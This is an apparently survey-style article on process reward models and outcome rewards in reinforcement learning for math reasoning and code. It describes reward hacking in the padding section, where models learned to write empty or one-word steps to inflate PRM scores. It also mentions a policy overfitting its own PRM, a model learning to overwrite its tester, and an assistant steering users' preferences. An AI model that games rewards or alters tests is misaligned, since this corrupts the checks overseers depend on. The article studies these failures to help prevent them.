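Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) generated step labels automatically in *Math-Shepherd*. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer and based the labels on estimates of that potential.

1. Take a solution and cut it off after the step in question.
2. Have a language model, called the completer, finish it several times. They used eight continuations.
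3. Compare each final answer with the answer key.
4. Label the step with the share of continuations that are right (the *soft* estimate), or with 1 if at least one is right and 0 otherwise (the *hard* estimate).

The table shows the results this might give for the pens problem if the completer sometimes subtracts incorrectly and sometimes corrects a wrong product.

| Step | Continuations ending in 15 | Soft label | Hard label | Correct? |
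|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 × 6 = 28 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | No |
| 9 + 6 = 15 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 6 + 4 = 10 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | No |

B's mistake gets a hard label of 1 because one continuation happened to recover from it. More continuations make such errors more likely. If the completer recovers from a mistake 10% of the time, the mistake has a 34% chance of getting a hard label of 1 with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. This fits the Math-Shepherd team's results when they labelled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. Hard labels matched the manual labels 86% of the time with four continuations and less often with more, while soft labels kept improving. However, PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well, and the team used hard labels because they were easier to train on.

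When a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote 256 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, the Math-Shepherd PRM chose a correct answer for 44.5% of problems, compared with 40.4% for the ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. When a DeepSeek model wrote the solutions, the PRM's lead over the ORM shrank to 1.7 points. Math-Shepherd also reports that a small reward model choosing among a larger model's solutions could do worse than voting. On MATH, its automatic labels gave better results than PRM800K, probably because its dataset was four times larger and because PRM800K consists of solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the open models in the test.

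The labels take a lot of computation. Yuan and colleagues note that a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations, and they measured that producing the data and training on it took about 38.8 times as much computation as one version of their own method, which uses only outcome labels.

### Step scores from outcome labels

Yuan and colleagues train an ORM whose score compares two language models. One is the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and the other is a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

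$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Training raises this score for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the rest. Because a solution's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the score is a sum over tokens. Adding up only the tokens in step $t$ gives that step an *implicit reward*:

$$r_t = \beta \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{step } t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

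To see why this can estimate a chance of success, let $q_t$ be the sum up to the end of step $t$, and imagine the reference model finishing the solution from there in every possible way. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big] = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, y_{\le t})\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)} = e^{q_t/\beta},$$

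where $y_{\le t}$ is the solution up to the end of step $t$. The score of an unfinished solution is therefore a kind of average over the scores of its possible endings. A small $\beta$ moves this average towards the best ending, like Math-Shepherd's hard estimate, and a large $\beta$ moves it towards the ordinary mean, like the soft one. The identity holds for any two language models, though, so it doesn't guarantee that the scores are accurate. That depends on how well the outcome training worked.

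Suppose the reference model is the example policy, and training on outcomes has changed its shares of A, B, C and D from 30, 40, 5 and 25% to 69, 12, 11 and 8%, as the correctness reward did in the first section. With $\beta = 1$, the tokens where the two models differ get the following scores.

| Token | Reference model | Trained model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (start of A or B) | 0.70 | 0.81 | +0.14 |
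| 24 (the product in A) | 0.43 | 0.85 | +0.68 |
| 28 (the product in B) | 0.57 | 0.15 | −1.32 |
| 9 (start of C) | 0.05 | 0.11 | +0.83 |
| 6 (start of D) | 0.25 | 0.08 | −1.17 |

The scores locate B's mistake without any step labels. But they also give C's invalid step a total of +0.83, the same as A's correct multiplication, because the only information about quality came from the final answers.

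In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the best version of this method learned from pairs of right and wrong solutions. Its best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over three generators and three values of $N$, was 50.4%, compared with 47.8% for their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve accuracy further, though they caution that those labels are noisy and that a better training method might make use of them. After training, the language model that was best at choosing solutions was much worse at writing them, solving 25.8% of the problems itself, compared with 45.2% before.

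Cui and colleagues turned implicit rewards into a reinforcement learning method called PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards). According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME derives token-level rewards during training from outcome labels alone. It adds these rewards to the ordinary outcome reward and compares each rollout with the others in its group, without dividing by the standard deviation. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) stresses that earlier work used implicit rewards only to rank finished answers, while PRIME uses them to compute the advantages that update the policy.

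### Finding the weakest link

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that implicit rewards spread credit evenly. The loss depends only on the sum of the step scores, so it pushes every step's score in a solution equally hard. If a ten-step solution has one mistake, training also lowers the scores of the nine correct steps. Other solutions can undo some of this damage. In the pens example, A's successes raise the score of the opening 4 that B's failures lower. But a correct step on a hard problem may appear almost only in failed solutions, and then little pushes its score back up.

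They also object to labels from rollouts, because a later mistake can lower the score of an earlier, correct step. Their own method starts from the principle that a solution is only as good as its weakest step. The PRM estimates, for each step $t$, the probability $p_t$ that the solution contains a mistake by that point. A weighted average then combines these estimates into one probability for the whole solution:

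$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

Training compares $\hat{p}$ with the outcome label, which is 1 if the final answer is wrong. The weights are largest at the points where the PRM gives the highest estimates of a mistake. With estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.37, while the weighted average is 0.52 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.87 with $\alpha = 0.2$.

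The softer weights ensure that every step gets some training. Taking only the highest estimate would follow the principle more directly, but it failed in practice. The full solution is enough to predict the outcome, so the PRM learned to give meaningful scores only to the last step.

This method has the same problem as C, because it labels every solution with a right answer as free of mistakes. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a separate experiment that avoids it. They took solutions from PRM800K and kept only whether each contained a mistake, not where the mistake was. With these labels, the method nearly matched a PRM trained on the full step labels. A PRM can apparently learn to locate mistakes from labels that record only whether a solution contains any, but checking the final answer is not enough to produce those labels.

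### Writing a critique before scoring

The PRMs described so far produce numbers directly. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes these *discriminative* PRMs from *generative* ones, which write out an assessment. For C's step, a generative PRM might write that 9 is the number of pens given away and 6 is the size of a pack, so their sum doesn't count anything in the problem. It would then mark the step as incorrect. The probability it gives to the word "correct" when it marks the step can serve as the score.

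Writing a critique lets the model work through the problem before judging a step, and a person can read its reasons. It also takes more computation than reading the solution once, and a persuasive critique can still be wrong. According to the survey, generative PRMs usually learn from step labels, as discriminative PRMs do. A developer can also prompt a general language model to criticise each step without this training.

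### Tests of finding the first mistake

Best-of-N selection tests a PRM only indirectly, because it counts any solution with the right answer as a success, even if some of its steps are wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether a model can find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

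In one example, the task is to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the false claim that $\theta$ and 180° − $\theta$ have the same cosine. The correct identity is $\cos(180° - \theta) = -\cos\theta$. The next step applies a true fact about cosines to the wrong angle. A model tested on the benchmark has to identify only the step with the false claim.

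Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled the solutions. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because no three of five experts agreed on the label. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed less than half the time.

When experts labelled the solutions, they found mistakes in the working of 3.5% of those with right answers for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The share rose with difficulty for every model tested, though the figures may be different for current models because those tested date from 2024 or earlier. Solutions like C are therefore rare on school problems and common on hard ones, where an answer check is least able to reject them.

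*ProcessBench* reports an F1 score, the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. A PRM that accepts 90% of sound solutions but finds the mistake in only 30% of flawed ones scores 45, and a PRM that accepts every solution scores 0. Zheng and colleagues found that most existing PRMs did poorly on problems from outside GSM8K and MATH. A PRM they trained on PRM800K's human labels did better, as did general language models prompted to criticise each step. The best open critic, QwQ-32B-Preview, was about as good as GPT-4o but worse than OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini.

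Jia and colleagues include smaller critics and newer PRMs in their comparison. The table shows F1 scores for PRMs they trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and for a prompted critic of the same size. PQM trains a PRM to rank steps by their chance of success.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
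| PQM | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| Implicit rewards | 45.2 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 32.5 |
| Math-Shepherd labels | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 |
| Prompted Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 32.6 |

The weakest-link method has the best average but scores below the untrained critic on both olympiad sets. Jia and colleagues chose its $\alpha$ using the benchmark's MATH problems, so its MATH score is somewhat inflated. They used the same problems to set score thresholds for PQM and implicit rewards. They also say that their method still lags behind PRMs trained on human step labels.

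The same PRMs rank differently when they select among finished answers. In Jia and colleagues' best-of-N tests, the weakest-link method averaged 55.2% and Math-Shepherd labels 53.8%. Implicit rewards averaged 49.6%, slightly below the 50.2% of majority voting. Math-Shepherd's labels estimate the chance of success, which is useful for picking a right answer but much less useful for finding the first mistake. The results contradict those of Yuan and colleagues, who found implicit rewards better at selection. The two studies used different training solutions and base models, and Jia and colleagues didn't use the pairwise version that had worked best.

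*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) also suggests that step labels remain important for finding mistakes. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had the advantage of additional large-scale step labels, achieved the best overall result on the benchmark. The paper's new method beat it by 4.2% on the MATH problems, and beat a PRM trained on step labels in the same experimental setup by 9.2%. A PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low F1 score.

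## Using step scores in reinforcement learning

A PRM that works well for selecting among finished solutions may still work poorly as a reward. Best-of-N selection doesn't change the policy, but training moves it towards whatever scores highest, including text that the PRM overrates.

### The first controlled comparison

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using one 70-billion-parameter base model. The *final-answer error rate* is the share of problems the model gets wrong. The *trace error rate* is the share of its right answers that rest on at least one wrong step, according to human raters. Solution C would count as a trace error. In a real example, the problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes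 his mask twice each time. The model reached the correct answer, 12, through the wrong step "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day".

All the reinforcement learning in the study was expert iteration, the loop of sampling, selecting and fine-tuning that STaR also uses. The versions differed in how they selected solutions to train on.

- Final-answer RL kept solutions with the right answer.
- ORM-based RL sampled 96 solutions per problem and kept the one with the highest ORM score.
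- PRM-based RL sampled 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, and continued from there until the solution was complete.

Training started either from a model fine-tuned on GSM8K's written solutions or from the base model with five worked examples in its prompt (a "few-shot" start). Uesato and colleagues count this supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as process supervision because it teaches every step. The few-shot start with final-answer RL is closest to pure outcome supervision, since the five examples are the only written solutions it uses.

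At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem. The final answer came from either a majority vote or a vote weighted by a reward model's scores.

| Training | Vote | Trace error, % (range) | Final-answer error, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Majority | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) | 22.3 |
| Few-shot + final-answer RL | Majority | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) | 23.5 |
| SFT | ORM-weighted | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 14.8 |
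| Few-shot + final-answer RL | ORM-weighted | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 16.6 |
| Few-shot + ORM-based RL | ORM-weighted | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 13.8 |
| SFT + ORM-based RL | ORM-weighted | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 12.7 |
| SFT + PRM-based RL | PRM-weighted | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 12.9 |

The lower end of each range includes only errors that both raters saw, and the upper end includes errors that either rater saw. With majority voting, the outcome-trained model got almost as many answers right as the SFT model but made more trace errors. The ranges overlap so much that the size of the difference in trace errors is uncertain.

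Most of the improvement from the first row to the last two comes from the weighted vote. With this vote and no reinforcement learning, the SFT model reached 4.4% and 14.8%. A fairer test has each model write a single solution, always taking the most probable token. Final-answer error was then 41.1% for SFT and, for RL starting from the SFT model, 35.0% with final-answer rewards, 34.4% with the PRM and 31.2% with the ORM. With majority voting, the four figures were 22.3%, 20.2%, 17.6% and 17.8%. Training on a reward model's choices therefore worked better than training on an answer check, but step labels gave no clear advantage over outcome labels. The PRM had few labels to learn from, since people had annotated only 1,560 solutions.

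### Why an outcome model judged steps

The ORM learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right, but its predictions agreed with human step labels more often (85% of the time) than with the outcome labels (77%).

Suppose a solution begins with 4 × 6 = 24 and then subtracts wrongly. Both steps get a failing outcome label, though a human would mark the first as correct. Many other solutions begin with the same multiplication and reach the correct answer, so an ORM trained on all of them will tend to score that step highly. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer and compare. This would explain why ORM-based RL cut trace errors from 12.4% to 5.5% for the few-shot model, even though nobody had labelled its steps.

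They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. Even within mathematics, it may depend on how hard the problems are. *ProcessBench* later found mistakes in about half of the solutions that reached the right answer on its hardest problems, so outcome labels are a much worse guide there to whether the steps are correct.

In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the outcome. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction, which could learn to steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits, an action earns no extra reward for changing their preferences later. This safety argument for process supervision doesn't depend on accuracy, but experiments on school word problems can't test it.

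### Step rewards in GRPO

Expert iteration uses scores only to choose training examples. Shao and colleagues use a second version of GRPO that puts the scores directly into the policy gradient.

1. A PRM scores every step of every rollout in the group.
2. The program subtracts the mean of all these scores and divides by their standard deviation, which gives each step a normalised score $\tilde r$.
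3. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones.

If step $j$ of rollout $i$ ends at token $e_{i,j}$, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \sum_{j:\; e_{i,j} \ge t} \tilde r_{i,j}.$$

The sum includes later steps because an early step affects everything after it. Suppose a group contains only solutions A and B, and the PRM gives them plausible scores.

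| Step | PRM score | Normalised | Advantage of its tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4 × 6 = 24 | 0.9 | +0.98 | +1.96 |
| A: 24 − 9 = 15 | 0.9 | +0.98 | +0.98 |
| B: 4 × 6 = 28 | 0.1 | −1.26 | −1.96 |
| B: 28 − 9 = 19 | 0.3 | −0.70 | −0.70 |

Outcome-based GRPO would give +1 to every token of A and −1 to every token of B. The step version concentrates the penalty on B's wrong multiplication. When Shao and colleagues compared the two on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, step rewards gave better results on GSM8K and MATH. Both versions took their scores from learned reward models, so the experiment doesn't compare step scores with an answer check.

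### Earning reward by padding

Adding up step scores gives the model an incentive to write more steps. A's scores total 1.8. Suppose B follows its two bad steps with four empty restatements of the question, and the PRM gives each restatement 0.95 because it contains nothing false. B's total is then 0.1 + 0.3 + 4 × 0.95 = 4.2, more than twice A's, even though B's answer is wrong.

GRPO's normalisation weakens this exploit but doesn't remove it. In a group of A and the padded B, the wrong multiplication still has an advantage of −0.93, but the first restatement gets +2.48, compared with +0.93 for A's correct multiplication. With 29 restatements, even the wrong multiplication has a positive advantage, and both of A's steps have negative advantages.

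*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that learned to exploit step scores during training. Gao, Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on MATH with PPO, adding a PRM's step scores to the reward for a right answer. The model learned to write many short steps, such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9. Later steps shrank to a single word or an emoji. One such response, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, earned a total of 146.42. Accuracy ended up lower than with the correctness reward alone. DeepSeek's R1 team avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks partly because of this kind of reward hacking.

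Adding an ORM's score to the correctness reward did no better than using the correctness reward alone. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because an estimate of correctness adds nothing when the true result is available. Uesato and colleagues found that ORM-based RL beat final-answer RL, but they used the ORM to choose among 96 solutions. Many of these may have had the right answer, so the ORM could favour those with better steps.

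A length penalty didn't reliably remove the reward for padding. When Gao and colleagues added nonsense steps to correct solutions or repeated a step from the middle, the padded versions could still receive a higher reward than the originals.

They proposed two other changes. *Clip* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step score and replaces any positive result with 0. With $\eta = 0.9$, A gets 0 and B gets −0.8 − 0.6 = −1.4, whether or not the restatements are included. *Delta* rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so most of the scores cancel in the total. Both changes made training more stable.

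### Scoring a solution by its lowest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trace the hacking to a mismatch. Best-of-N selection often judges a solution by its lowest step score, while reinforcement learning adds the scores up. Their method, PURE, trains for the minimum as well:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1, \dots, r_n)\big].$$

If step $w$ has the lowest score, that step and every step before it receive $r_w$ as their return, which PPO or GRPO turns into an advantage. Steps after $w$ receive 0. On this measure, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.1, and adding restatements to B cannot raise its minimum.

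To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues transform the scores and then add them up as usual:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

The weights are largest for the lowest scores, and as the temperature $T$ approaches 0, the sum approaches the minimum step score. Padding affects the total more at higher temperatures. With $T = 1$, the four restatements raise B's total from 0.19 to 0.56, whereas with $T = 0.1$ it stays at 0.12. Because the weights add up to 1, the total can never exceed the highest step score, however long the response is.

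In one of the paper's training examples, the model has to rotate a complex number. Its response has three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. Summing the step scores made the planning steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. Using the minimum score instead made every step less likely, with the largest drop for the first wrong step.

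"Stop Summation: Min-Form Credit Assignment Is All Process Reward Model Needs for Reasoning" tests a process reward model, trained on PRM800K, as a source of rewards for three Qwen2.5 models. When the step scores were summed, training collapsed almost at once. When the minimum step score was used instead, the models did about as well as those trained on an answer check and needed only 30% as many training steps. The best result came from adding a 10% share of correctness rewards, with which Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks.

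Using the minimum step score gives the policy an incentive to write fewer steps, since each extra step is another chance of a low score. Cheng and colleagues still saw policies that wrote one step or none, and they changed the baseline to discourage one-step responses. They also traced sudden collapses, within five updates, to long, repetitive responses that the answer checker had accepted as correct.

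### Rewarding progress

Another way to stop padding is to use the change in the chance of success, one of the measures in the previous section, as each step's reward. Let $V_t$ be the chance of reaching the right answer after step $t$, and $V_0$ the chance before the first step. Each step earns $r_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$. In the total, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

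$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t = (V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + \dots + (V_n - V_{n-1}) = V_n - V_0.$$

A restatement doesn't change the chance of success, so it earns nothing. For the policy that solves the pens problem 35% of the time, solution A earns 1 − 0.35 = +0.65 in total and solution B earns 0 − 0.35 = −0.35, however much padding they contain. A plain correctness reward gives each solution as a whole the same advantage. Progress rewards therefore leave the goal unchanged and only move the credit to the steps that changed the chance of success.

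Progress can also be measured by the chance of success of a model other than the policy in training. A's subtraction earns nothing when measured by this policy's chances, but if a weaker model fails one time in eight from that point, the subtraction earns +0.125 by that model's chances. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analyse a method of this kind by Setlur and colleagues. They prove that using any fixed policy's advantages as step rewards gives the same best policy as the original reward. The proof uses an identity much like the one above to show that the two objectives differ only by a constant.

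They also show that rewarding steps with the chance of success, without the subtraction, can lead to a worse policy. In the pens problem, A would earn 1 for each of its two steps and 1 for every restatement after them. Gao and colleagues' PRM was trained on automatic labels of this kind.

The derivation assumes accurate values of $V$, but in practice they are estimated from extra rollouts or by a learned model. A policy could still gain reward by writing text that falsely raises the last estimate, $V_n$, though never by more than $1 - V_0$. Replacing $V_n$ with the actual result of the answer check removes that gain. Progress rewards don't correct the reward for the invalid step in solution C, which still earns as much as the multiplication in solution A.

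### Consulting the PRM only when every answer is wrong

A third repair limits when step scores are used. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) addresses groups in which every rollout fails, where the answer check gives GRPO no training signal. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 46% of MATH problems had no correct rollout before training, and 40% still had none after one pass of GRPO. On DAPO's harder problem set, the figures were 83% and 78%.

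Their rule depends on the group's results.

- If some answers are right and some are wrong, use ordinary GRPO and ignore the PRM.
- If all are wrong, give each step the sum of its own and all later PRM scores, then normalise these sums across the group.
- If all are right, leave the PRM out, because the policy can already solve the problem.

In the table, each score is the average over the six mathematics benchmarks in their comparison, after training the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

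| Reward | When the PRM counts | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check, GRPO | Never | 24.8 |
| Answer check, Dr. GRPO | Never | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores | Always | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores | Only when all answers are wrong | 26.7 |
| Sums of later step scores | Always | 21.7 |
| Sums of later step scores (VeriGate) | Only when all answers are wrong | 27.8 |

Restricting the PRM to failed groups raised the average by 16.7 points for the product of the scores and 6.1 points for the sums. When the PRM was used for every group, the sums did about 12 points better than the product, but the restriction cut that gap to about one point.

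Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate improved this model by about 20% and a 7-billion-parameter model by 12%, but these figures are averages of relative gains. VeriGate scored 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points higher than GRPO on the two models, and only 1.2 points higher than Dr. GRPO on the smaller one. The larger model's biggest relative gain, on AIME, amounts to one more problem solved out of 30.

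They also checked for reward hacking by scoring responses to hard problems with a second PRM not used in training. The policy trained on products of step scores averaged 0.51 on its own PRM and 0.03 on the second. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies answered under 2% of these problems correctly, so the first had apparently learned features specific to its own PRM.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that their advantages don't change if every summed reward in a group is increased by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. Padding does change them, because it helps one rollout more than another. If a group contains B and its padded version, VeriGate's formula gives the wrong multiplication an advantage of −1.24 in the short version and +1.22 in the padded one. The rule limits this damage to problems where every attempt fails, but those made up at least 40%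 of the training problems at the start.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to single responses. For one problem whose answer is 117, a correct response receives a reward of 1 regardless of its PRM score. A known near miss, 118, receives 0.6, and any other response receives its PRM score. A response that goes in circles without reaching 117 loses 0.3 as a penalty for padding.

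### Does outcome supervision need more data?

All these repairs assume that step scores are worth having. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie question whether they are needed in principle. They consider a fixed set of rollouts for which only the total reward is known. A program can fit a reward for each step so that the sums match the known totals, then train a policy as if someone had measured the step rewards. With $N$ rollouts of $H$ steps, the error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most about

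$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. $C$ measures coverage, meaning how much more often the new policy takes any particular action in any particular situation than the policy that produced the data.

When many rollouts pass through the same situation, different beginnings combine with different endings, so large errors in the fitted rewards would show up in some of the totals instead of cancelling out within every rollout. Learning from step rewards depends on the same coverage term. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than step supervision, up to factors that grow as a power of $H$, and that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

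The result is weaker for language models because their state is all the text so far, so different beginnings never lead to the same state, as different moves can in a board game. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that coverage of single actions then reduces to coverage of whole rollouts, which can be exponentially worse. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 choices, it is about a million times as likely to produce the complete sequence. The bound then guarantees little for either kind of supervision.

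The theorem also assumes that the total is the sum of the true step rewards. An answer check gives C full marks. If the goal is valid reasoning, that total is wrong and the theorem doesn't apply.

Factors that grow as a power of $H$ also leave room for a large practical difference. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that outcome supervision needs about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples for a chain of $n$ steps, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100, because the learner has to work out which step failed. The thesis treats this as compatible with Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's result. It recommends process supervision when a developer can verify that a chain has no redundant steps, and otherwise considers outcome supervision equally efficient.

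The practical case for dense rewards rests on speed. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, trained a classifier to tell actions in successful attempts from actions in failed ones. They added its verdict, within fixed limits, to the reward for success. Training converged about twice as fast for a large pretrained robot model, and some tasks became learnable that had not been with the success reward alone. They prove that the extra reward doesn't change which policy is best when each action has a predictable result. Writing a token meets that condition, but their experiments were all on robot control. (The next section takes up credit across tool calls, where a language model also acts on an environment.)

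### Mixing step and answer rewards in a small model

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, measured how the balance between the two rewards affects a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO, using the reward

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1 - \lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}.$$

The process reward, calculated without a PRM, was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in the reference solution, with a penalty if the model wrote more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

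| Weight on process reward ($\lambda$) | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 63.7 |
| 0.9 | 61.1 |
| 0.5 | 57.4 |
| 0.1 | 49.3 |
| 0.0 | 53.8 |

The untrained model scored 33.1%, but it was prompted to answer without reasoning, so part of every gain may come simply from writing out the steps.

The process reward was still a single number for each rollout, so it didn't identify which step was wrong for GRPO. It gave partial credit to wrong answers with some correct steps, which matters for a weak model whose five attempts may all fail. It also used information from the written solutions that the outcome reward did not use. The experiment therefore supports partial credit from reference solutions more than learned step scores.

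Higher accuracy didn't bring better reasoning. On a sample of 45 test questions, 22% of the traces from the model trained on process rewards alone were valid, compared with 40% for the model trained on outcome rewards. Their lengths differed from the reference by an average of 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6 for the outcome-trained model. The paper's abstract contradicts these results, saying that process rewards alone did better than outcome rewards on both measures. The mixture with $\lambda = 0.9$ did best, with 60% valid traces and an average difference of 3.5 steps, so a small outcome reward may have discouraged unnecessary steps.

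Palandye and colleagues ran each setting once and gave no confidence intervals. They describe the ten-point gap between pure process and pure outcome rewards as indicative only. They attribute the dip at $\lambda = 0.1$ to a conflict between the two signals, but without repeated runs it could be chance. A larger model solves many more school word problems unaided, so it would gain less from partial credit. Also, few tasks come with a reference calculation for every step.

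## Training on code and tool use

A word problem has one answer to match, but a coding task may come with dozens of tests, so the reward designer has to decide how much reward to give a program that passes only some of them. Tool use makes training harder still, because the model acts many times before it gets a reward and part of the text in each rollout comes from the tools.

### Running a program to score it

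A training system has to run a program to score it. It does this in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory, so that a faulty program can't damage anything outside.

1. Take the code from the marked block in the rollout.
2. Run the unit tests on it, and stop it if it exceeds the limits.
3. Turn the results into a reward. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A partial-credit reward is the share of tests passed.

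Partial credit gives a weak policy something to learn from, but it can favour the wrong method. Suppose the task is to find the smallest number of packs that contain exactly $n$ pens, given the pack sizes on sale. Seven of the ten tests use packs of 1, 5, 10 and 25, and three use unusual sizes such as 1, 3 and 4. A *greedy* program, which always takes the largest pack that still fits, passes the seven tests with the usual sizes. For six pens in packs of 1, 3 and 4, it takes three packs (4 + 1 + 1) when two would be enough (3 + 3). Searching through all combinations gives the right answer for any sizes, but a search program that mistakenly counts one pack too many fails every test and so earns less credit than the greedy program.

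The table shows the GRPO advantages when a group of four rollouts contains these programs.

| Program | Tests passed | Advantage, all-or-nothing | Advantage, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 10 | +1.73 | +1.09 |
| Greedy | 7 | −0.58 | +0.27 |
| Greedy | 7 | −0.58 | +0.27 |
| Search with a slip | 0 | −0.58 | −1.63 |

Partial credit reinforces the greedy program and penalises the nearly correct search most. If the group has three greedy programs and one search with a small mistake, the all-or-nothing reward gives no training signal, while partial credit gives each greedy program an advantage of +0.58.

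The same bias affects a policy's expected reward. Suppose the policy can always write the greedy program, but its attempts at the search succeed with probability $q$ and otherwise fail every test. With partial credit, the greedy program gets an average reward of 0.7 and the search gets $q$, so the search does better only when $q$ is above 0.7. With an all-or-nothing reward, the search does better at any $q$ above 0, but if $q$ is 0.01, most groups will contain no success to learn from.

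One compromise is to give the harder tests more weight. If the three unusual cases count for 0.2 each and the other seven share the remaining 0.4, the greedy program scores 0.4. None of this helps if the tests leave out unusual pack sizes, because the greedy program then passes everything. This is the problem of leaky test suites described in the section on answer checkers.

### From one program to a repository

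In a repository task, the model gets a bug report and a copy of a software project. It searches the code, opens files, edits them, runs the project's tests and reads the errors, often many times. When it submits its changes, the training system typically runs the tests that failed because of the bug, along with others that passed before and should still pass. The model must not be able to alter those tests or the program that runs them, because Khalifa and colleagues found that a model can learn to overwrite its own tester.

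These rollouts are long. In one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training divides credit among actions. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on AIME 2025. An all-or-nothing reward provides at most one bit per attempt, or less than 0.02 bits per turn over 64 turns.

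Training on repository data can use single-turn tasks, where the model writes one response and gets its reward immediately. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, note that GRPO and similar methods had succeeded mostly on such tasks. They include SWE-RL, a 2025 project that trained on the history of open-source software, among these successes.

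### Reasoning with a tool

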